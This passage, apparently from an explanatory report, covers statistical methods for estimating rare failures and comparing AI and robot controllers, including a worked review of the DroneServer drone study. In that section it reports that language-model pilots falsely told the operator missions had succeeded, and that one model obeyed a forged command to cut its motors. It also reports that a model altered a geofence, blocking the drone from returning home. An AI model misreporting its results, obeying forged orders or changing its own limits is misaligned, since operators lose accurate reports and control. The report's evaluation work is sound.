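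The real error is somewhat larger because copies of the same saved moment have the same history up to that point. If the outcomes of two such copies had a correlation of 0.1, the error would rise to about 27%.

Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, warn that with too few levels most runs end before they reach the target, while too many levels add a lot of overhead. In this example, spreading the 3,000 runs over two stages would give an error of 27%, and eight stages would give 19%, so three is close to the best choice.

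A related method, subset simulation, applies the same multiplication to descriptions of scenarios. It keeps the most dangerous tenth of the scenarios tried, makes small random changes to them, keeps the new scenarios that are at least as dangerous, and repeats. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests self-driving systems, reports that practitioners use such techniques and consider the large number of variables in a traffic scene the techniques' main limitation.

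Subset simulation works on hosted language models too, because it only needs prompts and answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often prompts from a fixed random distribution cause extremely long answers, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. In a moving vehicle, such an answer would cause a long delay. But their prompts are random strings of tokens, so the rates don't apply to a vehicle's real camera frames and instructions.

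All splitting methods need a measure of how close a run is to failure. Dengler, Budde and colleagues (2025) point out in *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* that splitting breaks down when a failure depends on hidden timers that this measure leaves out. The measure can also leave out a language model's reasoning. For example, a model may mistake a pedestrian for a shadow while the car is still 10 seconds away, and a measure based on distance would rate that run as safe. If no run in the first stage contains such a mistake, the estimate misses those collisions unless the mistake occurs in a later stage.

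### Restarting a language model

Simulators can usually save the position and speed of everything in a scene. When a language model is in control, the tester also has to save the harness's state, including the conversation, any notes, recent actions, the current command and when it expires. Some harnesses also pass the model's earlier reasoning into later calls. If the tester restores only the visible text in such a harness, the copy lacks that reasoning and is a different controller from the one in the original run.

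Each copy then needs new random draws. If the model runs at temperature zero on a deterministic server and the simulated traffic follows a script, all 14 copies of a saved moment will play out identically and add no information.

A run may also reach a danger level while the model is still thinking. On a private server, the tester can save the tokens written so far and let each copy continue from them. Testers usually can't do this with a hosted model. The car may have come this close because the answer was slow, and a new answer may be quick, so restarting the call would bias the result.

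In their 2026 paper, Dengler and colleagues solve a similar problem for machine parts that fail or get repaired after random times. They redraw the duration of a running timer only from values longer than the time already elapsed. A tester could do the same with a model call. If the call had been running for 8 seconds at the saved moment, the harness would repeat it until an answer took at least 8 seconds. This gives the right distribution as long as the server is as busy as it was during the original call. However, if only one answer in ten takes that long, each copy needs about ten calls. It is simpler to check the danger levels only right before a call begins.

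### Rare scenarios and rare choices

A controller that always fails in one scenario out of 1,000 has the same overall failure rate as one with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in every scenario. If p(s) is the chance of failure in scenario s, the overall rate is

p = Σ P(s) p(s)

The overall failure rate p can be small because the scenarios that cause failures are rare (small P(s)) or because the controller rarely fails in any given scenario (small p(s)). Importance sampling over scenarios can make the predictable controller's failures hundreds of times more common in testing, but it doesn't help with the unpredictable controller, which is equally likely to fail in every scenario. Testers can tell the two apart by repeating a scenario in which the controller has just failed. In 30 repeats, the predictable controller fails every time, while the unpredictable one probably never does.

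Language models have failures of both kinds. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three small models on school maths problems, changing the names and numbers to make about 100,000 variants of each problem. For one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. They searched for such inputs with the cross-entropy method, which starts with random variants and then, in each new round, samples the values that appeared in failures more often. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this cut the number of answers needed for one problem by a factor of up to 156.

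In this experiment, a failure meant that the majority vote over several answers was wrong, so most failures were systematic, and these are easier to find by choosing inputs. With a Qwen model, plain sampling needed 3.7 times as many answers as the method when each vote used four answers, and 16 times as many when each vote used 16. A vehicle usually acts on a single answer, so voting doesn't filter out its random errors, and the savings would probably be smaller. The researchers also reported only the problems on which a model failed often enough to measure.

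### Making a rare choice more common

To study rare choices, a tester holds the input fixed and changes how the model chooses. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, do this with a modified copy of the model. They first define the event, such as a certain word appearing in the text. Over 300 rounds of training, they adjust the copy's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the event becomes more likely. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the training strengthens the penalty when a few samples start to dominate the estimate. They then sample texts from the copy, and each text y in which the event occurs counts with the weight

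w(y) = Πₜ p(yₜ | earlier tokens)/q(yₜ | earlier tokens)

where p is the original model's probability for each token and q is the copy's.

They tested two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million weights and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion, on 319 events in three families. In the largest family, a given token had to appear in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. In the second, three given tokens had to appear, in a set order or in any order. In the third, a profanity detector had to score the text above a threshold. The rarest events had a probability of about one in a billion. To check the estimates for given tokens, they calculated accurate reference values from the model's next-token probabilities.

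The method was used to estimate the probabilities of single tokens in 50-token texts from GPT-2. For tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 samples put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 92 million. Including the training of the copy, the method took about 950 times less compute.

How much computation the method saves depends on how rare the event is. For three tokens in order with a probability of about one in 10,000, it took more than twice as much computation as plain sampling, because the training takes the same effort however common the event is. At about one in a million, plain sampling took 35 times as much computation as the method. A tester worried about failures in one run out of 3,000 may therefore gain nothing from it.

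The method needs access to the model's weights because it trains a modified copy of the model. It also needs the original model's probability for every token in each sampled text, including any hidden reasoning. Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't get the weights or these probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar method that shifts the model's internal activations instead of changing its weights, which also requires access to the model's internals. Yang and colleagues report that this second method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful outputs with probabilities around one in 10,000.

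Nobody has shown that such methods work for a reasoning model controlling a vehicle. The weight is a product over all tokens, so small differences compound. If the copy made each token 1% more likely than the original did, the weight would shrink by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A text that the copy made less likely than the original did would then count far more than the rest.

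Yang and colleagues tested texts of at most 50 tokens. Their training also needed a signal that rises as the event gets closer to happening. Such a signal is easy to provide when the event is a given word appearing in the text, but harder for a collision, which also depends on the simulator.

With a hosted model, a tester can still repeat a single saved decision thousands of times without running a simulator. At 5 seconds per call, 10,000 repeats take about 14 hours if run one after another. The result applies only to that input, so the tester has to choose inputs where a bad decision would do real harm.

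### Finding failures without measuring their rate

Developers need examples of failures to fix a controller, and a search can find these without measuring how common they are. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for collisions in the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulated scene, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random noise shifts the other vehicle's perceived position. The truck never collided in 2,000 plain runs.

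They then tried two search methods. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program chooses the noise at each step. It loses points when a run ends without a collision, but fewer if the vehicles came close or the noise was realistic. In diffusion-based failure sampling, a generative model produces whole noise patterns, and the researchers repeatedly retrain it on the 30% that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle.

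| Method | Test runs | Share with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random noise | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Both methods chose noise that leads to collisions, so neither search result is a collision rate. The noise from adaptive stress testing was also extremely improbable, on average less likely than the noise from the diffusion method by a factor with hundreds of digits. Turning the collisions into a rate would require weighting each one. Adaptive stress testing tended to find the same kind of collision repeatedly, so a weighted estimate would probably miss the other kinds. The plain noise was also pessimistic, because the researchers set it at the largest error the sensors' specification allowed.

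The searches needed more runs than the table shows. Each method first trained for 1,000 runs, and tuning the stress test took about 4,500 more. The searches still found collisions that developers can study. The researchers classed four of the diffusion method's nine collisions as unavoidable, because the truck could not have braked hard enough, and attributed the other five to the planning software. The stress test's learned noise also caused a collision in all 200 runs when the researchers moved the cut-in point five metres in either direction.

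### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

A failure rate from a simulator applies to the real machine only if the simulator is accurate. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, describe two common ways to combine simulated and real runs. Testers can use the simulator to choose which real tests to run and then weight the results, as in importance sampling. Or they can run some scenarios both in the simulator and on the real machine, and use the differences to correct the simulated average.

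*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies the correction method to robot arms. With N simulated runs and n scenarios tested both ways, the basic estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

where f is the simulated outcome and y the real one. Suppose an arm fails in 8% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 50 scenarios tested both ways, it fails six times in reality and four times in simulation, and all four simulated failures are among the six real ones. The correction is 2/50, or 4 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 12%. Its standard error is 2.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the real trials alone.

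This works even if the simulator's failure rate is wrong, as long as the simulator fails in mostly the same scenarios as the real robot. If the simulated and real failures were unrelated, the standard error would be 6.0 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. The tester also has to pick the 50 scenarios for the real tests at random, because a correction based only on easy or safe scenarios won't apply to the rest.

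Mahboob and colleagues propose a method that can use simulators with the wrong failure rate, if they predict which real tests will go better than average. Before each real test, a set of varied simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the current average. The program places an imaginary bet on the prediction, and the size of the bet sets the weight of the real result in the final average. The researchers prove that this weighted average is more accurate than a plain one if the weighting reduces variance by more than the square of the bias it introduces. Growing winnings are a sign that the bets are helping.

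A simulator may also rank controllers correctly without reproducing their rare failures accurately. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a neural network that generates the video a robot would see after each action. The network's ranking of eight robot controllers closely matched a leaderboard based on real trials. But a ranking depends mostly on common failures, and a network trained on few examples of a certain kind of accident may never generate one.

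Real trials can't correct for this unless they include the rare failure. At the walking robot's rate of one failure in 2,800 runs, 50 real trials have a 98% chance of containing no failures. If the paired simulated runs also contain none, the correction is zero, and the formula gives the simulator's failure rate with a very small standard error. The 50 real trials alone rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

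## How to compare two controllers fairly

A tester limited to 100 runs of a controller could cover 100 scenarios once each or ten scenarios ten times each. Both give an average over 100 runs, but the average from 100 scenarios is about twice as precise.

### Dividing a fixed number of runs

With m scenarios and k independent runs of each, the variance of the average is

σ_b²/m + σ_r²/(mk)

where σ_b² is the between-scenario variance and σ_r² the run-to-run variance within a scenario. Suppose these are 0.09 and 0.16. A controller with these values might succeed half of the time overall, with a success rate in any one scenario that is typically 30 points above or below that.

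| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 2 | 5.8 points |
| 20 | 5 | 7.8 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10.3 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | 9.5 points |

Running each scenario once gives the most precise average, but it can't show how inconsistent the controller is. Running 50 scenarios twice each makes the average only 0.8 points less precise and lets the tester count how often the results differ. For a yes-or-no outcome, the share of scenarios where the two runs differ is on average twice the run-to-run variance, or about 16 of the 50 in this example.

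Repeats make more sense when scenarios are expensive to set up. If a new scenario costs c_s and each run costs c_r, the best number of runs per scenario is about

k = √[(c_s/c_r) × (σ_r²/σ_b²)]

If setting up a scenario costs nine times as much as a run, k is 4.

Studies using AlpaSim, Nvidia's open-source simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, have differed in how many scenes they use and how often they run each one. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) ran each model once in each of 913 scenes. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) ran each scene twice, using one set of 150 scenes and another of 100. With the variances above, the standard error would be 1.7 points for the 913 scenes and 3.4 for the 150, but only the repeated runs could show how often a model fails in a scene where it has also succeeded.

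### Running both controllers in the same scenarios

In a paired comparison, both controllers face the same scenarios, and the tester compares them scenario by scenario. A hard scenario lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out. The variance of the average difference is

σ_d²/m + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(mk)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the two controllers' run-to-run variances, and σ_d² measures how much the true gap between them changes from scenario to scenario. Detecting a gap between 60% and 70% takes about 356 runs per controller with separate scenarios. If difficulty contributes a variance of 0.09 to both controllers and the gap is the same everywhere, pairing reduces this to about 212. In that case σ_d² is zero, so 106 scenarios run twice are as good as 212 run once. If one controller is better at junctions and the other on open roads, σ_d² is large and more scenarios are again the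 better investment.

When each controller runs once in each scenario and either passes or fails, testers can use an exact paired test. The test counts only the scenarios in which one controller passed and the other failed. If the controllers are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that passed. The motorway experiment by Qiu and Schotten used the same ten random seeds for every setting, but no run crashed, so there were no scenarios the test could use to compare collisions.

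Testers can give both controllers the same starting scene, but they usually can't match the models' random sampling. Even a shared random seed wouldn't help much, because two models assign different probabilities to the same words, so the run-to-run variance remains. The scenes also diverge once other cars react to the controllers. This doesn't favour either controller, but it makes pairing the runs less useful. Recorded traffic keeps the scenes aligned, but recorded cars can't react, so one may drive into the back of a controlled car that brakes unexpectedly.

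### Two analyses of one paired test

Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) give an unusually complete account of a paired test in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*. They ran a model trained for driving twice in each of 150 AlpaSim scenes, then added a conventional emergency brake that slows the car when a detector finds an obstacle in its path. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or leaves the recorded route. Otherwise, the score depends on how far the car gets.

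The brake raised the average score from 0.517 to 0.599, and the 95% interval for the gain, 0.023 to 0.143, excludes zero. But 41 scenes improved and 28 got worse, which gives a p-value of 0.15 on a sign test. The two results are compatible because a sign test counts only the direction of each change, so a scene that goes from a crash to a full score has the same weight as one that loses a few points. The interval is more relevant to someone who cares about the average score. However, a tester who chose the analysis after seeing the data could report either success or failure.

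The number of scenes in which the car caused a collision fell from 34 to 11 on average, but the number in which another vehicle hit it from behind rose from 15 to 24. The score doesn't fully reflect this increase, because a rear-end collision only stops the car from earning more progress. Hiratsuka and colleagues acknowledge that abrupt braking is a real hazard. They also tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, so it may do less well in new ones.

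The model without the brake scored 0.499 in its first set of runs and 0.534 when the researchers repeated them. That difference of 0.035 is almost as large as the 0.038 improvement they measured for another change, a learned filter on the camera image. The two sets ran on different graphics chips, so hardware may explain some of the difference.

### Does reasoning help Alpamayo-R1?

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia's paper on its reasoning model for driving, compares the model with a version trained to plan without reasoning. Both drove in 75 difficult 20-second AlpaSim scenarios.

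| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Left the drivable area | 17.0% ± 3.0 | 11.0% ± 2.0 |
| Close encounter with another road user | 4.0% ± 3.0 | 3.0% ± 2.0 |
| Kilometres between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| Kilometres between events, without rear-end encounters | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The paper describes these results as a 35% reduction in off-road driving and a 25% reduction in close encounters. Nvidia's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B*, the model card of a later version, repeats both percentages. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3% of 75 scenarios, or from three to about two, so the 25% reduction amounts to roughly one scenario.

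The off-road result is stronger. If each version drove each scenario once, the rates would correspond to 13 departures from the road without reasoning and 8 with it. The p-value then depends on how many scenarios both versions failed. It is lowest if the reasoning model left the road only in scenarios where the other version did too. In that case, only the version without reasoning failed in the other five scenarios, and the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06. If the two never failed in the same scenario, the split is 13 to 8 and the p-value is 0.38.

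The ± values suggest that Nvidia repeated the test, although the paper doesn't define them or give the number of runs per scenario. With one run in each of 75 scenarios, a rate of 17% would have a standard error of 4.3 points, which is more than the 3.0 in the table. Repeated runs make the estimates for these scenarios more precise, but they don't add new scenarios. Even if unlimited repeats showed that reasoning always prevents the failure in five scenarios and changes nothing in the other 70, a test across scenarios would still give a p-value of 0.06. The results somewhat favour reasoning, but 75 scenarios are too few to establish whether it helps in similar ones. Nvidia used 913 scenes for its later Alpamayo 2 Super, which would reduce the standard error of a 17% rate to about 1.2 points.

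The choice of outcome matters as much as the number of scenarios. The distance between events increased by about a third, but it hardly changed when rear-end encounters were left out. Each run also ended at the first event, so a car that left the road early could no longer have a close encounter. A model that stays on the road longer has more time to have one, which makes its encounter rate look worse.

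Which of two controllers looks better can depend on the measure. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) compares the Qwen-Drive model with Alpamayo 1.5 under the same settings. Both had at-fault close encounters in 11.0% of cases. Qwen-Drive had more close encounters overall (41.0% against 37.0%), but it left the road less often.

### Checking results as they arrive

Real robot trials are run one at a time, so testers want to stop once the answer looks clear. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra check raises the chance of wrongly declaring one controller better, and with unlimited checks this error is certain to happen eventually. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) confirmed the problem in simulation by applying a standard test after every trial. They then built a sequential test, STEP, that keeps the chance of this error within a set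 limit.

The tester first chooses a limit on the chance of declaring a false winner, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials, such as 50 per controller. STEP spreads the limit evenly, so that chance can grow by up to 0.1 percentage points with each trial per controller. Before the experiment, a program calculates how likely every possible pair of success totals would be if the controllers were equally good. It repeats this for many success rates, then marks pairs as stopping points until another would exceed the allowed chance of a false winner.

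For example, suppose both controllers succeed half of the time. The chance that the new one succeeds in its first three trials while the old one fails in all three is 1.6%, far above the 0.3% allowed by then. The chance of the same split after four trials is 0.39%, just under the 0.4% allowed, so the comparison could stop there if none of the allowance had been used earlier.

Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to finished experiments to see when the testers could have stopped. The towel, spill and carrot tests used real robots and a 5% limit, and the other three were simulations with a 1% limit.

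| Task | Success rates | Runs per controller | Stopping point with STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Clean up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Put a spoon on a towel | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 40.0% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
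| Stack cubes | 0% and 3.0% | 500 | 225 |

The three simulated tasks would have needed 392 runs per controller instead of 1,500. The paper's best-known figure, a saving of up to 32%, is relative to other sequential tests, so the saving over a fixed number of runs can be much larger. Even with sequential testing, a small difference takes many trials to detect. If the true success rates matched those measured in the carrot tests, a confident decision would take about 500 trials per controller.

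STEP assumes that every trial is a fresh draw from the range of situations the tester cares about. The towel test doesn't fit this assumption well, because its 50 trials repeated five starting positions ten times each. The result is convincing for those five positions but is much weaker evidence about others. STEP also uses only each controller's total number of successes, so it doesn't benefit from matched scenarios.

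### When partial credit helps

A robot that drops the cup just before the shelf and one that never moves both fail, but they clearly differ in ability. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to graded scores between 0 and 1. Their method, N-SCORE, works like a gambler's bankroll that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the program multiplies it by

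1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)

where r_new and r_old are the two scores and ξ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet, which the program sets from earlier trials only. If the new controller is no better, the bankroll doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A tester with a 5% error limit can therefore check after every pair and declare the new controller better once the bankroll reaches 20. If the scores were always 0.8 and 0.4 and ξ were 0.5, the bankroll would grow by 20% each time and pass 20 after 17 pairs.

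Because the formula uses the difference within each pair, matched scenarios can help. They make the differences steadier without weakening the guarantee.

The researchers tried the method on data from an earlier study that compared a pretrained robot policy with one trained from scratch. The table gives the combined number of runs for the two policies.

| | Fixed number | Success or failure (STEP) | Partial credit (N-SCORE) |
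|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five real tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |

N-SCORE would have needed 1,488 simulated runs, more than STEP, if each run had been scored only as a success or failure. The saving therefore comes from the more detailed scores, not from a better test.

Partial credit makes a comparison more trustworthy when the steps it rewards are necessary for the task and the testers decide in advance how much each step is worth. The earlier study did this, with equal weights for the steps and six to eight possible scores per task. It also helps if the person scoring the videos doesn't know which controller each one shows, since partial credit leaves more room for judgement.

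Partial credit becomes less trustworthy when readers treat progress as success. On a real apple-cutting task, 50 runs per policy weren't enough to tell two policies apart by success rate, but 29 were enough with partial credit. This supports the claim that one policy gets further, not that it finishes more often. If one delivery robot completes half of its trips and never leaves the depot on the rest, while another always breaks down 80% of the way there, the second averages 80% progress and the first only 50%, even though the second never delivers a parcel.

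Safety needs its own score for the same reason. A car that completes 90% of a route and then hits a pedestrian shouldn't get a score of 0.9.

### Comparing many controllers

The Bonferroni correction divides the error limit by the number of comparisons, so testing many models takes more runs. Comparing all 36 pairs of nine models roughly doubles the number needed, and distinguishing 60% from 70% then takes about 740 runs per model instead of 356. Comparing only eight new models with one reference model takes about 580 runs per model.

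Snyder and colleagues used this correction to rank four robot policies from RoboArena, a collection of crowd-sourced tests on real robots. N-SCORE separated all six pairs with 1,419 trials in total. A more general sequential method would have used 1,881 and still left one pair undecided.

A set of tests needs a correction for multiple comparisons when a win on any one task would be enough for the headline claim, but not when the claim requires a win on every task. The STEP study tested whether one policy was better on all three simulated tasks. It limited the chance of a false positive to 1% per task and added these to get an overall limit of 3%. That is valid but stricter than necessary. If the claim is false, the policy is not better on at least one task, and making the claim would require a false positive on that task, which has at most a 1% chance.

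### The DroneServer study: accounting for every trial

A test needs a clear list of runs, because good statistics can't make up for an unclear one. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) is a useful example of how to report runs. It describes DroneServer, software that lets language models fly drones by calling tools. In the main simulated tests, eleven model configurations flew a set of missions five times each on two kinds of autopilot, and the researchers judged success from flight data instead of the models' own reports.

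| | Trials |
|---|---|
| Scored | 1,037 |
| Void | 23 |
| Excluded because the researchers' own systems spoiled the flight | 10 |
| Total | 1,070 |

The scored trials include 27 flights with real drones. Ramos Silva and Burke treat these as demonstrations and don't compute a confidence interval from them. They include the flights in the overall count of 123 failures (11.9%), but leaving them out would change the failure rate only to 12.0%.

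The paper also reports how many trials the researchers left out, so readers can check how much the exclusions matter. If all 33 had been failures, the failure rate would be 14.6%. That assumption is pessimistic, but it may be right for some of them. In ten trials, the harness stopped the flight in mid-air because it had reached a limit on turns, time or cost, and the model may have caused that by using too many turns.

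The researchers also traced failures to their own software. In 16 trials, the server reported that a mission was complete although the drone had never flown it. In 62 of the 123 failed trials, the model reported success to the operator, and in 30 of those it was repeating a false message from the server. Separating software failures from model failures matters when ranking models, but an operator would still count the software failures against the controller, because the controller includes the harness.

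The researchers made four changes to the scoring rules after the flights, all of which favoured the models. For instance, a drone originally had to land within 15 metres of its target, but one of the tools gave the models 20 metres as the arrival distance. The researchers adopted 20 metres, which turned three failures into passes. The paper reports how much each change affected the results.

A perfect score can mislead when the scoring rule omits part of the task. One mission asked the model to take off, hover for about ten seconds and land. The scoring software checked the altitude and the landing but not the hover time. All 110 simulated trials passed, although only 26 drones hovered for between 8 and 12 seconds.

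### What 110 geofence trials prove

In another mission, the operator ordered the drone to fly 50 kilometres north, far beyond its permitted zone. The drone never left the zone in 110 simulated trials. The model refused the order in 48 of them, and the server blocked the command in the other 62.

All 110 trials used the same order, so they can't be treated as independent. If they could, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the escape rate would be 2.7%, or 4.7% for the server's block alone, which had only 62 attempts. But a fixed rule that rejects a point 50 kilometres away will reject it every time. The 62 blocks are therefore closer to one independent test of the rule than to 62, and the upper limit from one independent test is 95%.

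The trials are good evidence that this order fails with these models and this server, but little evidence about what happens with a waypoint just inside the boundary, a strong wind or a fence with the wrong coordinates. Testing those cases would require varying the order, the boundary and the weather. In a mission to find a hospital, one model uploaded a new fence around its destination, and the system then refused every command that would have brought the drone home.

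### The cost of real hardware

Robot teams can reasonably object that hundreds of real runs are impractical, because every run takes staff time and a bad one may break the machine. Snyder and colleagues say that teams usually run 10 to 60 trials per setting.

Hundreds of runs are sometimes feasible. If a robot arm needs three minutes per run, including the reset, 356 runs of each of two controllers take about 36 hours, or 21 hours with well-matched scenarios. The two studies that supplied the real-robot data for N-SCORE included over 4,500 runs in total. With sequential tests, large differences also take few runs to establish, as in the spill task.

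The objection is much stronger for cars, where every scenario may need a closed course, other vehicles and a crew. In that case, teams can compare the controllers in a simulator and use real runs to check the simulator. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an invented example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). It later increases the simulated runs to 50,000, which reduces the standard error of the simulated rate to 0.07 percentage points. Any comparison with the road still has a standard error of at least 0.8 points, because there are only 500 road scenarios. A team with only 20 real runs can't verify a simulator's near-miss rate.

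High costs don't make a small sample more informative, but a team that can't afford either option can still make a smaller claim. Ten real drives can show that a controller is able to complete a course, and the team can publish them as a demonstration without ranking the controllers.

### A protocol for testers

A tester could write down the following plan before the first scored run.

1. Define the unit of independence. This is usually one scenario, with a fresh conversation and no shared notes for each run. If the controller carries notes from one run to the next, the whole session is one unit. Calculate intervals and p-values from units, not from runs.

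2. Describe where the machine will operate and draw scenarios from that description at random. Run both controllers in every scenario at least twice, in alternating order, so that busy servers and worn tyres affect both equally. Keep the test scenarios away from the developers. In Nvidia's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the organisers run each entry on private scenarios.

3. Freeze the model version, reasoning effort, prompts, harness, simulator and hardware. A single setting can matter enormously. In the DroneServer tests, Grok 4.20 obeyed a forged order to cut the motors in all ten simulated trials with reasoning off and in none with reasoning on. If a provider changes the model halfway through, start again.

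4. Keep the world moving while the model thinks, and record the latency of every call. Rankings from a paused simulator may not carry over to real time.

5. Choose one primary outcome and the analysis for it, such as the paired difference in the share of runs that reach the destination without a collision. Check that the scoring software measures everything in the instructions. Label all other results as secondary.

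6. Record every collision, whoever caused it, with the impact speed or change of velocity. List the worst ones individually. If there are none, report the upper limit on the collision rate. If that limit is too high to be useful, plan a separate rare-event test.

7. Decide the smallest difference worth detecting and the largest affordable number of runs. Then either fix the number of runs or choose a sequential test, and accept "no decision" as a possible result.

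8. List every comparison that could lead to a claim, including those between prompts and settings. Divide the error limit among them, or name one main comparison and treat the others as exploratory.

9. Release the prompts, model outputs, commands, timings and outcome of every run. Include void and excluded runs with the reason for each, and report how the result would change if they had all been failures.
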